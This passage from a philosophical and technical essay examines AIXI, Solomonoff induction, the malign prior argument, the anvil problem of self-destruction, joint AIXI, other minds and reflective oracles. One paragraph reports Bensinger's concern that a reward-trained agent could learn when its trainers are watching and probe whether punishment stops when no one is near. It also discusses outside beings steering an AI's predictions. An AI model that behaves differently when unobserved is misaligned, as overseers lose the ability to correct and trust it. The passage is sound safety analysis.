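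Xu also estimates that it would take at least a megabyte to specify that someone is using a particular version of the prior to make an important decision. Any program that fits the data would have to be at least that long, so describing the beings' universe would take up only a small part of it. The beings could also concentrate on the cases they care about. If they ignored all but one universe in a million or a billion, and all but one decision in a thousand, they would gain an advantage of 30 to 40 bits over a program that spread its predictions evenly.

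These figures are guesses, and the 8 bytes for intelligent life is the weakest, since nobody has found a pattern that produces it. Hutter's figures also suggest that an ordinary theory plus the address of one observer might take a few thousand bytes, far less than the megabyte. Chance events could account for some of the difference, because an ordinary program has to record the outcome of every quantum event that affects the data. But the beings would have to match the same outcomes, so those bits give them no advantage.

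The beings also face practical difficulties. Nothing in their universe indicates which cells the observer program reads. They may be unable to control the cells that are simplest to specify, for example because the program starts reading long before life evolves. The simulations would also take computing power that they might prefer to use for something else. Xu replies that they could write in many places at once, all within their reach. These places would not have to be the simplest to specify, as long as the resulting programs were simple compared with others that predict equally well.

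Wyeth at first rejected Christiano's argument because the beings' program, like the ordinary one, has to specify a particular planet. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) gives the reason for taking it more seriously. The beings would simulate only places where somebody makes decisions, so their program needs no extra bits for most of the planet's address. The ordinary program does need those bits, because nothing in the Solomonoff prior favours percepts that reach a computer or a brain over percepts from the inside of a star. The remaining question is whether the laws of the beings' universe take more bits than the address of one decision maker in ours. Wyeth cannot settle this but thinks the address cannot take many more bits than the laws. Those laws give rise to intelligent life, so a program containing them would need few extra bits to pick out intelligence,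 and that would make the decision maker easy to find.

Wyeth also quotes a version by Dai in which both universes have the same laws. If the beings ran a trillion simulations, each about as easy to find as the original, together they would outweigh the original by about a trillion to one, which is equivalent to a saving of 40 bits.

On the other side, Wyeth notes that the beings' universe would have to be simple, and that life would have to evolve there fairly early, because specifying a very late time can take many bits. Its inhabitants would also need a lot of computing power and a strong wish to influence other universes. Even then, the hypothesis loses weight each time a good opportunity to interfere passes and the percepts continue as normal. Wyeth concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw but that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

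Part of the problem may not depend on programs or percepts. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, holds that the Solomonoff prior is not essential, because a more general argument about simulations leads to the same problem. If so, realists who don't use the Solomonoff prior face much the same worry. Wyeth's point about the inside of a star is more specific. A person who considers whether they live in a simulation already knows that they are a thinking being on a planet, whereas under the Solomonoff prior a program needs additional bits to encode that information.

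### The same gap from the other side

Phenomenalists start from one person's experiences, so they never had to specify who or where that person is. Hutter describes a young child in a similar position, who takes itself to be the centre of the world, always at coordinates (0, 0, 0). The difficulty for phenomenalists was to get from one person's experiences to a wall that anyone could see in any light. A world program starts with the wall and has the difficulty of locating one observer. Both difficulties exist because what someone sees depends on the wall, the lamp and the observer together.

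The problem of locating the observer is therefore related to Chisholm's objection, but it has different consequences. Chisholm's argument showed that Lewis's translations were false, whereas a long program for locating the observer only makes a hypothesis less probable. The disputes about door numbers and simulators are new, because they arise only when someone assigns prior probabilities to ways of locating an observer. Lewis and Chisholm didn't need to do that to argue about what "this wall is red" means.

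## When the sensor or the agent itself is altered

The observer that a hypothesis has to locate is a physical thing that can break. Chisholm's argument against Lewis relied on this, since a person with numb fingertips can touch a doorknob and feel nothing. Likewise, something may cover a robot's camera, jam its arm or crush the computer that does the agent's reasoning.

AIXI can deal with a damaged camera or arm. A red filter over the lens changes the percepts by a rule that a short program can compute, so a world with the filter in it is another of AIXI's hypotheses. The same is true if a fault crosses two wires, so that the command for the left arm moves the right one. *Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) describes every sensor and actuator as having settings that the agent controls and conditions that the environment controls, such as whether something blocks the view. The agent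 can treat those conditions, like the filter and the crossed wires, as hidden facts about the world.

Damage to the computer is harder to handle because AIXI is a Cartesian agent, meaning that it treats its own computation as outside the world it predicts. The term comes from René Descartes, who held that mind and body are distinct. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses the buttons but does not think that the game is running the player. This assumption is false for a robot, because its computer is part of the world it predicts.

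### The anvil argument

*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) uses a dialogue with an imaginary defender of AIXI to explain what might go wrong. Suppose AIXI controls a robot and considers dropping an anvil on the robot's computer. AIXI's formula depends only on which percepts would follow. If all its percepts so far have come from a laboratory, AIXI will probably expect to go on seeing the laboratory. If it has learned that the camera lens gets gritty, it might even expect a clearer view once the camera is out of the way.

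The argument depends on program length. Let p be the shortest program that reproduces everything AIXI has received, and let p′ be the same program with an extra rule that ends the percepts when the anvil lands. If the rule takes 20 bits, p has about a million times the weight of p′. A longer program normally makes up for its lower weight by correctly predicting data that the shorter program gets wrong. But this rule has never applied, so both programs fit the past equally well and the odds stay at a million to one. Only what happens after the anvil lands could change those odds, and if p′ is right, the agent won't be there to learn from it.

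Bensinger's imaginary defender objects that Solomonoff induction can predict an ending. After 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, one of the leading programs should continue with 2 and then zeros forever. Bensinger replies that a robot's history, unlike this countdown, is a complicated record in which every run of zeros has eventually stopped. He compares AIXI to someone who has had several strange accidents while making toast, and asks what probability that person should assign to the next attempt ending the universe.

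The defender also suggests that people could train AIXI to avoid danger by lowering its reward whenever the robot goes near a cliff. Bensinger thinks this would teach the agent what its trainers consider dangerous and when they are watching. It would not help with dangers the trainers had not thought of, and AIXI might test whether the punishments stop when nobody is near the button.

### Endings and blank screens

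Bensinger showed drafts of the argument to three AIXI researchers and posted their comments anonymously. One replied that receiving no more percepts is not really different from receiving the same blank percept, with the same reward, forever. AIXI considers every computable possibility, including that one. The researcher conceded that AIXI might drop an anvil on itself before learning that this is bad, but said the same is true of any agent that has to learn, including a human.

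A theorem supports the first part of this reply. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, start from the fact that some programs print a certain amount and then nothing more. Because of them, AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. They interpret the missing amount,

L(h, a) = 1 − Σ P(e | h, a),

as the agent's probability of dying after history h and action a. If AIXI gives 60 per cent to one percept and 30 per cent to the only other, its probability of death is 10 per cent. They then replace the missing amount with a special percept that repeats for ever with a reward of zero, and prove that every policy has exactly the same value as before. Neither an ending nor an endless zero adds anything to the expected total.

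So AIXI can, strictly speaking, represent its own end, but the representation fixes the value of death at zero. As a result, subtracting a constant from every reward can change which action is best, which it normally would not. Suppose an agent that knows its environment expects a reward of 0.5 on each of the next ten steps if it survives. Living is then worth 5 and dying 0. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, living is worth −5 and the agent prefers to die.

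The theorem also doesn't show that AIXI will give death a realistic probability. Martin and colleagues prove that surviving makes the agent more confident that it is safe. Suppose it starts with even odds between two environments that differ only in that one has a 10 per cent chance of killing it at each step and the other never kills it. The chance of surviving 50 steps in the dangerous environment is 0.9^50, or about half of 1 per cent. An agent that survives them will therefore put the odds at about 194 to 1 that it is in the safe environment, even if it has just been lucky.

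Most of this is ordinary reasoning, since someone who has crossed a bridge 50 times has good evidence that it will hold. But it applies only to risks the agent has taken. If AIXI has never jumped off the cliff, a hypothesis that the jump is fatal and one that it is harmless have predicted the same percepts so far, so their relative odds have not changed. Likewise, a long and careful life gives AIXI no evidence that it would survive the anvil. Its prediction depends on which hypotheses already had more weight, and Bensinger argues that hypotheses in which the percepts never end always have more.

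### A viewpoint and a memory chip

A program can predict blankness without containing any rule about endings. For example, a single world program that computes the laboratory, the robot and the anvil can be paired with either of two observer programs. One reads the light that reaches a viewpoint that moves with the robot's head. The other reads the chip where the camera stores its pictures. Until now, both have given the same percepts.

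| Event | Program that reads the viewpoint | Program that reads the chip |
|---|---|---|
| The robot looks around | The room | The room |
| The camera cable comes loose | The room | Blank |
| The battery runs down | The room | Blank |
| The anvil crushes the camera and chip | Continued images | Blank |

The program that reads the chip needs no extra code for the last row, because the world program contains the laws that determine what an anvil does to a chip, and there are no more pictures to read once the chip is in pieces. An observer program that went on producing pictures from the chip's old position would need extra code to draw them. The rule in p′ added 20 bits only because p was a viewpoint program.

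It is hard to judge which of the two programs is shorter. The viewpoint program has to reproduce the camera's resolution and colour errors, while the other has to find a chip and decode what it stores. But small accidents provide evidence for choosing between them. Suppose, for illustration, that the viewpoint program starts out 50 bits shorter. When the cable first comes loose, the viewpoint program needs a 30-bit rule such as "blank while the cable is out". A flat battery requires another 30-bit rule. The program that reads the chip predicts both faults with no additional code, so it is now 10 bits shorter and has about 1,000 times the weight. The agent will then expect blankness after an anvil hits it, although none ever has.

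A reader made a similar objection in the comments on *The Problem with AIXI*, arguing that programs which make unnatural predictions about the agent's destruction are not shorter, because they have to treat one piece of the universe as special. Another reader answered that every program AIXI gives weight to must do this, since that piece is the one that matches the agent's percepts. Both are partly right. An observer program has to pick out the camera somehow, but one that also exempts the camera from the ordinary effects of anvils needs more code.

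Another comment describes a case closer to death. An AIXI agent might run on several machines in different cities that share their data. Each time a machine is destroyed, the part of the percept from that city goes blank and the agent can no longer act there. From this it could predict what would happen if it lost the last machine, much as people learn that they are mortal by seeing others die.

An observer program that finds the chip by its position may instead read a meaningless pattern from the crushed metal. If it reads the reward from the same place, the reward will be meaningless too. Some versions of the program might therefore predict a high reward after the anvil falls. Ordinary faults would be evidence against many of these versions, but probably not all.

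Hutter apparently doubts that the anvil would be a problem in practice. Wyeth, who discussed it with him, reports in another comment on Bensinger's dialogue that Hutter expects an agent to model its own hardware by watching itself through its camera, as a person who is writing sees the hand that holds the pen. Bensinger had pointed out that humans don't drop anvils on their own heads. One reader replied that their own children would have been maimed or killed by that kind of mistake long ago without parental supervision.

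### The idle processor

Hutter's expectation, as Wyeth reports it, has an exception. The agent may not be able to model the hardware that produces and stores its actions. Suppose the anvil misses the camera and crushes the processor that calculates the robot's actions. In reality, the arm stops moving. But AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take its actions as inputs, so any program that lets those actions affect the world has to insert them somewhere. If a program inserts them in the wires that lead to the motors, the simulated processor plays no part in moving the arm, and the program predicts that the arm will still carry out the agent's actions after the processor is destroyed. An agent relying on this program might remove the processor to save power.

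A program could insert the actions further back, for example in the processor's last memory register. Damage to that register would then stop the actions from reaching the arm, as it should. But wherever the program inserts the actions, everything earlier has no effect on them in the model. With the register, that includes the circuits that compare hypotheses and choose between actions.

A program that computed the robot's circuits without inserting anything would get the physics right and describe the agent more faithfully than any other hypothesis. But it would predict the same percepts whichever action AIXI was considering, so it could not affect which action AIXI chose.

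A reader of Bensinger's dialogue pointed out that there are also mixed programs, which accept AIXI's actions up to a certain point, then ignore them and let a subroutine in the simulated world control the robot. AIXI can therefore represent the loss of control, but it cannot represent a change in how it will choose. When it calculates the value of an action, it assumes that at every later step it will remember its whole history and pick the best action available. It could represent a blow that erased its memory only as something that happens to its actions after it has chosen them. It could not represent an upgrade as improving its reasoning, because the formula already assumes that its reasoning is perfect.

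Fox's page *Anvil Problem* mentions an argument that carefully changing how AIXI behaves after an action it would not have chosen might solve the problem in practice. Suppose engineers put electrodes in the processor and the robot turns left when the formula recommends right. Ordinarily, AIXI's history would record "left" as its own action, and AIXI would learn nothing about the electrodes. The revised agent ignores that record and recalculates what it would have done. It finds that it chose right, sees through the camera that the robot went left, and learns that interfering with the processor changes what the robot does. It could infer from harmless experiments of this kind that an anvil would change the robot's behavior permanently.

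This repair is promising because the agent can learn to protect its processor without representing its choices as the processor's output. But it relies on engineers to interfere with the processor safely before the agent can do so dangerously. It also assumes that the agent runs a very good approximation of AIXI. The repair handles upgrades less well than damage, because the revised agent assumes its recalculated choices are correct, and a real approximation's choices would sometimes be wrong.

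### An AIXI that predicts its own actions

A more direct approach is to stop treating actions as inputs from outside. Wyeth looked for a solid formal proof that AIXI cannot work as part of the world it acts in, but found none. This led Wyeth and Hutter to study joint AIXI, whose prior covers the whole sequence a₁e₁a₂e₂…, so the same rules can explain both actions and percepts.

Each hypothesis now gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts the agent's own behaviour. If hypothesis i starts with weight w_i, its weight after history h and a proposed action a is

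w_i(h, a) = w_i · ν_i(ha) / ξ(ha),

where ν_i(ha) is the probability that the hypothesis gives to the history followed by the action, and ξ(ha) is the same probability averaged over all the hypotheses. Suppose there are two, with equal weights. The first gives a probability of 90 per cent to the agent pressing a lever and predicts a reward if it does. The second gives 10 per cent to pressing and predicts no reward. When joint AIXI considers pressing, the first hypothesis gets 90 per cent of the weight, so the agent expects a reward with that probability. Ordinary AIXI would expect one with a probability of 50 per cent, because its own choice is not evidence for either hypothesis. Wyeth and Hutter describe the joint version as a kind of evidential decision theory, on which agents treat their own actions as evidence about the world.

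In the environment that returns each action as the next percept, an adversary can choose actions that make the joint predictor's total loss grow without limit, because the probability the predictor assigns to the whole run of correct percepts shrinks towards zero. The total loss of ordinary AIXI's predictor is bounded, because it gives a fixed positive weight to the short program that copies each action.

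No computer could generate the sequences that defeat the joint predictor. Wyeth and Hutter let an adversary choose these sequences because AIXI is uncomputable, so its actions may follow a pattern that none of its hypotheses can describe. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes a related difficulty for AIXI when the environment contains another AIXI.

The normalized version of the predictor avoids this failure. The original probabilities for the next symbol may add up to less than 1, as with ordinary AIXI, and normalizing divides each by their sum. If the predictor gives 60 per cent to the right percept and 10 per cent to the wrong one, the normalized probability of the right one is 60/70, or about 86 per cent. In any deterministic environment, the normalized probability of the correct next percept approaches 1 whatever the actions are, as long as the percepts continue.

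Martin and colleagues would count the missing 30 per cent as the probability of death. Normalizing makes joint AIXI better at learning how its environment responds, but it also removes any possibility that the sequence will end, so the agent would have to represent death as an endless run of blanks.

The failure of the unnormalized predictor matters only if joint AIXI would ever choose the adversary's actions, which is not yet known. Wyeth and Hutter think the positive result is unlikely to hold in environments with some randomness, but they have not settled the question. They would also like guarantees that the agent, like AIXI, learns quickly on the actions it actually takes.

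Even a full set of such guarantees would not solve the problem of the processor. An agent can predict correctly that its arm is about to move without knowing that a particular chip makes it move. Joint AIXI also still assumes, when it plans, that it will choose the best action at every later step. Self-AIXI, which Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues describe in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, goes further because it is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, go further still and define intelligence for an agent that its environment computes and can modify. In their most extreme version, the agent is only some bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter agree that this framework seems to cover every problem of this kind but suspect it assumes too little to be a useful theory.

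### Predicting percepts and standing outside the world

AIXI predicts percepts and also places itself outside the world, but an agent could have one of these features without the other. An agent could learn only from percepts but use hypotheses that compute its actions in a simulated processor. It would predict that the arm will stop when the anvil crushes the processor. Another agent could care about rocks and use hypotheses that describe them in detail, but insert its actions from outside as AIXI does. It might smash its processor and expect the arm to keep moving the rocks. So the mistake about the processor comes from placing the agent outside the world, and a more realist view of rocks would not correct it.

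Predicting percepts causes a different difficulty. The program that reads the viewpoint and the program that reads the chip can both fit every percept so far and still make different predictions about what follows the anvil. The two programs in the distant ship case also differed, over whether the ship still existed, but that difference could never affect what AIXI did. This one can, because the agent chooses an action by the percepts it expects to follow. Ordinary faults provide indirect evidence about which program is right, and beyond that the agent has to rely on its prior. A physicalist agent could not observe its own end either, and would also have to infer it from what happens to similar machines.

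Phenomenalists can make that inference too. Mill could expect to die without giving up his view of matter. Phenomenalists take a brain, like a table, to be a pattern in actual and possible experiences. As part of that pattern, people whose brains are crushed stop talking and moving. Phenomenalists have the same kind of brain, so they can expect the same to happen to them.

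## Other minds as parts of a program

A phenomenalist who expects to die because other people have died needs to know only that their bodies stopped moving. It is harder to explain how a phenomenalist could know that those people ever felt anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this problem as one of the simplest objections to phenomenalism, and a decisive one.

### Her pain and mine

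Suppose Ben sees Ann burn her hand. To conclude that she is in pain, he has to infer her body from his own experiences, and her mind from her body. By Hume's argument, he can infer a cause only if he has experienced that kind of cause together with its effect. This rules out both inferences, because he has never experienced Ann's body apart from his experiences of it, and he has never experienced her pain at all.

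A phenomenalist has to translate statements about other people into statements about his own percepts. For Ben, "Ann's hand jerked" becomes a statement about what he saw or would have seen. "Ann is in pain" becomes a longer statement of the same kind, about the cries he would hear and what he would see her do if he brought cold water. The translation mentions no feelings except Ben's own. If that is all he can mean, phenomenalism becomes solipsism, the view that his is the only mind.

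But when Ben says "I am in pain", he isn't describing his behaviour, and he doesn't need to observe it to know whether he is in pain. So "in pain" means something different when he applies it to himself than when he applies it to Ann.

Ayer accepted that, for Ben, Ann's pain consists in her behaviour. In *The Self and the Common World*, a chapter of *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), he argued that no evidence can make a completely unverifiable hypothesis probable. If Ben could not observe Ann's pain even in principle, talk of it would mean nothing to him. Since it plainly does mean something, Ayer concluded that Ben can observe her pain by observing her body, and ultimately by having certain sense-contents. On this account, a conscious person differs from an unconscious machine only in perceptible behaviour, and anything that would pass every conceivable test for consciousness is conscious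 by definition. Ayer denied that this made other people robots. He thought he had as good a reason to believe in other people as in material things.

*PASS symposium on Other Minds* (2003), a course handout, points out that Ayer still took first-person statements to report private sensations. With this reply, Ann and Ben must therefore give different meanings to her sentence "I am in pain". The view is also hard to state in general terms. Ayer wanted to say that everyone has private sensations, but when Ben says this about Ann, he is only describing how she behaves. Ayer eventually decided that the position was incoherent. According to *A Logical Positivist’s Progress*, a chapter on his changes of mind, he credited the argument to his doctoral student Martin Shearn. The chapter also argues that the 1936 theory was subtler than Ayer remembered, since the behaviour it appealed to included speech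 as well as bodily movement.

One could restore a single meaning to "in pain" by starting from either person. As Ayer explained in *The Concept of a Person* (1963), physicalists notice that Ben can observe only Ann's body and behaviour. They conclude that "Ann is in pain" is about her body and behaviour, and then that "I am in pain" is about the speaker's. Dualists start from Ben's own pain, which is clearly not behaviour, and conclude that he infers Ann's pain from her behaviour. They then have to justify that inference.

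Ayer tried several ways of justifying it. In 1940 he suggested that Ben could conceivably have had Ann's pain, because nothing in the pain itself makes it hers and not his. He withdrew this in 1946, arguing that, as people use the words, two people cannot own the same experience. He went back to behaviourism, the view that statements about minds are statements about behaviour, and gave it up again the same year. In his last paper he still had no solution that entirely satisfied him, but he expected to find one by combining the argument from analogy with the idea that conscious states best explain what people do.

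In the argument from analogy, Ben notices that burns hurt him and make him pull his hand away, sees Ann pull hers away, and infers that she is hurt too. Ludwig Wittgenstein objected that Ben is generalizing irresponsibly from one case. P. F. Strawson thought the argument could not begin, because Ben can ascribe experiences to himself only if he already knows how to ascribe them to others. G. E. Moore's objection, which Ayer also reports, applies specifically to phenomenalism. If the things Ben perceives exist only while he perceives them, Ann's body is a pattern in his own experience, and the analogy could show at most that some unconscious experience of Ben's accompanies it. Moore thought the argument worked well enough for people who believe in bodies that exist unperceived.

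Explaining Ann's behaviour by her pain does not help a phenomenalist much either. If Ben accepts this explanation, he has inferred a cause that he could never experience, and it is then hard to see why he shouldn't infer a table in the same way. A phenomenalist could start from everyone's experiences, as Pelczar does with potentials for experience. That avoids solipsism, but it doesn't explain how Ben knows that anyone else has experiences.

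### Two programs for a person

AIXI doesn't translate "Ann is in pain" into statements about its percepts, and its hypotheses can contain causes it never observes. Whatever part of a program produces a person's behaviour represents that person. This is close to the view that mental states cause behaviour and that other people's mental states best explain how they behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* describes this view as probably the most common among philosophers who work on the problem.

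But a program could also produce the behaviour without the mental states. Suppose one program computes what happens in Ann's nerves and brain, and another produces only her words and movements. If both predict the same percepts, no test could separate them, and the agent has to choose between them by length.

The crudest program that produces only behaviour is a table of responses. If the agent can ask Ann one of two questions on each turn, and her yes-or-no answer may depend on everything it has asked so far, the table needs 2 entries for the first turn, 4 for the second and 8 for the third. A table for 30 turns needs more than two billion entries in total. A table for 52 turns takes up over a petabyte, and a petabyte is Leuenberger's lower estimate for the memory of a human brain. As the number of turns grows, a program that works out the answers will soon be far shorter than the table.

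A better program for behaviour would use rules, and could be much shorter than a simulation of Ann's nerves. It might store a number that rises when she touches something hot, falls when she puts her hand in cold water, and makes her wince while it is high. But this number does much of what pain does. Functionalists, who identify a mental state by its role in producing behaviour, might say that a detailed enough program of this kind contains pain, in which case it would not be a program for behaviour without a mind.

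Percept-equivalence also requires such a program to do more than produce good conversation. The percepts have to match for every sequence of actions, including those in which the agent puts Ann in a brain scanner or watches a surgeon operate on her. The program for behaviour then has to compute what the scanner would show, and the more tests the agent can carry out, the more of Ann's insides the program has to compute. It can leave out much of this if the agent can only exchange typed messages with her.

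For an agent with a camera and a wide range of actions, the program that computes Ann's nerves is probably the shorter one. A world program already contains the laws that govern nerves, so the nerves need no extra code, just as the distant ship needed none. A program that applied those laws everywhere except inside people would need code to recognize people and more code to produce their behaviour. Nobody has written either program, so this is only a plausible guess. It also holds only if we ignore computing time, as the Solomonoff prior does. A practical system has limited computing time, so it may do better with a few rules about wincing than with a simulation of billions of nerve cells.

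If the guess is right, the agent has good reason to expect that something inside Ann produces her behaviour. Whether she feels pain is a separate question. On one view, feelings are an extra fact about the world, which accompanies nerve activity but has no effect on it. To include this fact, a program would need extra code that never changes the output. If that code took 20 bits, the odds would be about a million to one against such feelings. On another view, pain simply is a certain kind of nerve activity, so the original program already contains it and needs no extra code. A preference for short programs therefore supports opposite conclusions about Ann's pain, depending on one's theory of pain. The calculation against extra feelings would also count against Ben's own, which suggests that program length is the wrong way to decide whether Ann feels pain.

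Ben knows about his own pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the problem of other minds to the fact that people sometimes know directly that they are in a certain mental state but never know directly that someone else is. Nothing in AIXI's definition corresponds to Ben's direct knowledge of his pain. AIXI is certain of the reward it receives, but a low reward need not feel bad. So one reason the double meaning of "in pain" causes AIXI no trouble is that AIXI doesn't need to say "I am in pain" either.

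### Müller's observers

In *Law without law* (2019), the physicist Markus Müller uses the mathematics of Solomonoff induction in a theory that starts with observers and does not assume a world. He represents an observer's complete state, including its memory and current observations, as a string of binary digits. He postulates that the chance of each next state depends only on the present one and follows Solomonoff-style probabilities. In the simplest version, each step adds one digit b to the string x. The chance of b is M(xb)/M(x), rescaled so that the chances of 0 and 1 add up to 1.

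Such an observer can still seem to live in a world. Let μ be any computable rule for the probabilities of successive digits, and let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Müller proves that, with a probability of at least 2^(−K(μ)), the chances of the observer's next digits will converge to those given by μ. The program for μ computes a larger process that outputs the observer's string, and the observer can think of this process as the external world. Simple worlds are the most likely. In Müller's theory, though, the world is only a useful tool for predicting what the observer will see.

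Suppose Alice seems to live in a world of this kind and meets Bob there. The laws of her world give probabilities for what will happen in Bob's brain, and Müller writes these as P_3rd. But the information in Bob's brain is also a string, and therefore an observer's state. Under Müller's postulate, what that observer sees next has Solomonoff-style probabilities, P_1st. P_1st and P_3rd might differ. For example, Alice could be almost certain to see Bob watch the sun rise tomorrow, while the observer in Bob's state has a large chance of seeing something else.

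Müller proves that they agree in the long run. If z₁z₂…z_n is Bob's string so far and y is a possible continuation, then

P_3rd(y | z₁…z_n) − P_1st(y | z₁…z_n) → 0 as n → ∞,

with probability 1 by the laws of Alice's world. Alice's world is computable, and so is the function that reads Bob's string out of it, so P_3rd is computable as well. Solomonoff-style probabilities converge to those of any computable source. For example, suppose each sunrise adds a 1 to Bob's string and the sun always rises in Alice's world. P_3rd then gives no chance to a 0. After n sunrises P_1st gives it a chance on the order of 1/n for most n, or about 1 in 10,000 after ten thousand sunrises.

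The result assumes that Bob's string only grows, so he never forgets anything, and that he receives new digits forever. No human meets either condition, though Müller thinks ordinary people come close enough for the result to hold approximately. The agreement also appears only once Bob's string contains enough information.

The last condition leads to what Müller calls probabilistic zombies. Suppose it takes 20,000 bits to specify the laws of Alice's world and Bob's place in it, but a 500-bit program can print Bob's entire state. A slightly longer program can then print that state and continue in a completely different way. This program has roughly 2^19,500 times the weight of the program for Alice's world, so Bob is a probabilistic zombie, meaning that what Alice sees him do is a poor guide to what the observer in his state will experience. Müller's argument for when this happens is informal,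 and he presents it as a reasonable conjecture.

Müller (2025), in *Algorithmic idealism*, renamed the probabilistic zombie a "probabilistic changeling" because "zombie" gave people the wrong idea. His example is Charlie, a being in a simulated world whose state is complex enough to reveal that world's laws. The person running the simulation puts a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to Charlie's house. P_3rd changes at once, since the simulated Charlie will soon look surprised. P_1st depends only on Charlie's state, which the rabbit has not yet affected, so the original observer will probably go on to experience a world without the rabbit. The being who sees the rabbit has all of Charlie's memories and is conscious if Charlie was, but is a very unlikely continuation of Charlie.

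Death is another exception. If a meteorite kills Bob in Alice's world, his string ends there. In the simplest version of the theory, every state has a successor one digit longer, so the observer in Bob's last state must move to another state. Müller calls this subjective immortality. He leaves open what the observer would see next, which may depend on details of Alice's world and of Bob's state when the meteorite hits. The observer would also keep all its memories, but Müller suspects this follows only because the simplest version cannot represent forgetting.

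Many people will object that Bob's brain determines what he experiences. In an updated text, *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), Müller replies that two explanations can both be correct. For example, the Great Wall of China exists because people wanted protection from nomads, and also because of the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe. He thinks the brain and the Solomonoff-style probabilities both explain Bob's experience in ordinary life, and that the two explanations may diverge only in unusual cases such as duplication, simulation and death.

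The probabilities in this theory are chances, not beliefs. Müller imagines an insect crawling over the edge of a table. The insect has a large chance of experiencing a fall, even if it is too simple to believe anything. AIXI, by contrast, uses nearly the same formula to set how strongly it expects each percept. For such a predictor, the same convergence theorem means only that it would learn to predict the next digit if it received Bob's complete string. It would not learn from this whether anyone experienced the string.

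Müller assumes from the start, rather than infers, that every binary string is the state of some possible observer. He therefore rejects the charge of solipsism and suggests that in a sense all possible minds exist. The position is consistent, but it gives Ben no evidence about Ann's feelings. Müller applies his assumption to the contents of a hard disc as well as to a brain, and leaves aside the question of consciousness.

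### Predicting an equal mind

AIXI also has trouble with other agents that predict as well as it does, whether or not they feel anything. Its guarantee of learning depends on having the true environment among its hypotheses with positive weight, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. If the weight is zero, the usual limit on AIXI's total loss no longer applies. AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and no program can compute AIXI, so when it meets another AIXI, it may have no hypothesis that is exactly true.

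Replacing AIXI with an agent that a computer can run does not remove the difficulty. Suppose each of two agents considers every program that takes at most a second to produce its next output. Running all those programs one after another takes far longer than a second, so neither agent is among the programs that the other considers. Raising the time limit would let them consider slower programs, but it would also make the agents themselves slower.

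Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015, solve the problem in theory. An oracle here is an imaginary device that programs can consult about questions no program could answer alone. A program gives it a description of a machine T and a number p. The oracle returns "yes" if T outputs 1 with a probability above p, and "no" if the probability is below p. What makes the oracle reflective is that T may consult it too. (If T might run for ever without an output, the oracle treats it as though it had some definite probability of each output.)

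The oracle can avoid contradiction when a machine queries it about itself, because the rules allow it to answer at random when the probability is exactly p. Suppose T queries the oracle about whether T outputs 1 with a probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". A constant answer would be wrong, since T would always output 0 if the answer were always "yes" and always output 1 if it were always "no". But if the oracle returns "yes" half the time, T outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, so a random answer is permitted. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that consistent answers exist for all machines at once.

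Two people who predict each other are in a similar position. In the game of matching pennies, Ann wins if both coins show the same side and Ben wins if they differ. If Ann knew which side Ben would choose, she would match it, and if Ben knew that, he would switch. With a reflective oracle, each can choose heads with probability one half and predict that the other will do the same. Both predictions are correct, and neither player could do better by changing strategy.

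An agent that plans with a reflective oracle is itself a machine with access to the oracle, so it can be among its own hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, published in November 2025 by a mostly Google team that included Hutter, builds on this. Its idealized agents assign probabilities to whole universes that include the agents themselves, and they predict their own actions as well as their percepts. The paper proves that these agents have a grain of truth, even though their hypotheses cover every computable universe. Their predictions of one another therefore converge to the right probabilities, without an endless series of guesses about each other's guesses.

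The prior also leads these agents to expect others to resemble them. Suppose it takes a million bits to describe one agent. Describing two unrelated agents then takes two million, but describing two near-copies might take only a few thousand more than describing one, because most of the code can serve for both. Universes with similar agents therefore have shorter descriptions and more weight. The paper proves that, under a prior of this kind, an agent's own way of acting always carries some information about its environment. This is a version of the argument from analogy, and it offers an answer to Wittgenstein by giving the agent a reason to generalize from one case. AIXI can generalize from Ann to Ben, but not from itself to either of them, because its own computation is not part of any world it considers.

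This expectation can change what an agent does. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose two players each receive 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the other gets nothing. A player who assigns a fixed probability c to the other cooperating expects 3c from cooperating and 4c + 1 from defecting, so defecting always looks better. A player who thinks the other will make the same choice with probability q, whatever that choice is, expects 3q from cooperating and 5 − 4q from defecting, so cooperating looks better if q is above 5/7. For an exact copy q is 1, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* concludes that cooperating with one's copy is rational. Many decision theorists disagree, because the player's choice doesn't cause the copy's.

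The paper also proves that each such agent's behaviour eventually becomes nearly the best response to its own beliefs, though those beliefs can still be wrong about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. No computer can fully implement a reflective oracle. The agents also have to share the same oracle, which matters in games with several stable outcomes. If two drivers can both keep left or both keep right, for example, their shared oracle in effect determines which side they take. Two agents from different designers could not count on having a shared oracle.

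Even without an oracle, an agent can predict people without defining "she is in pain" in terms of its own percepts, so the translation objection does not apply to prediction. An ideal agent can also predict its equals. It remains open to doubt whether Ann feels anything while her nerves do what the program computes, a doubt Ayer hoped to remove by definition. More data would not settle it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone plugged in to another person's mental states, who would know directly that there was a pain but not that anyone else was feeling it. If an engineer wired Ann's nerves to AIXI's input, AIXI would learn to predict the signals, and its leading programs would probably model the burn on her hand as their cause, but nothing in those programs would settle whether the burn hurt her.

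## Valuing things beyond the percept stream

Whether the burn hurt Ann makes no difference to an agent's predictions, but it matters a great deal if somebody built the agent to spare her pain. Similarly, a program can predict every percept correctly without anyone knowing which of its states represent a diamond, but an agent can't try to make diamonds unless something connects that goal to its hypotheses. The best case for saying that phenomenalism's old problems return begins with this difference, since pursuing goals seems to require a link between percepts and physical things that prediction never needed.

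### Rewards inside the percept

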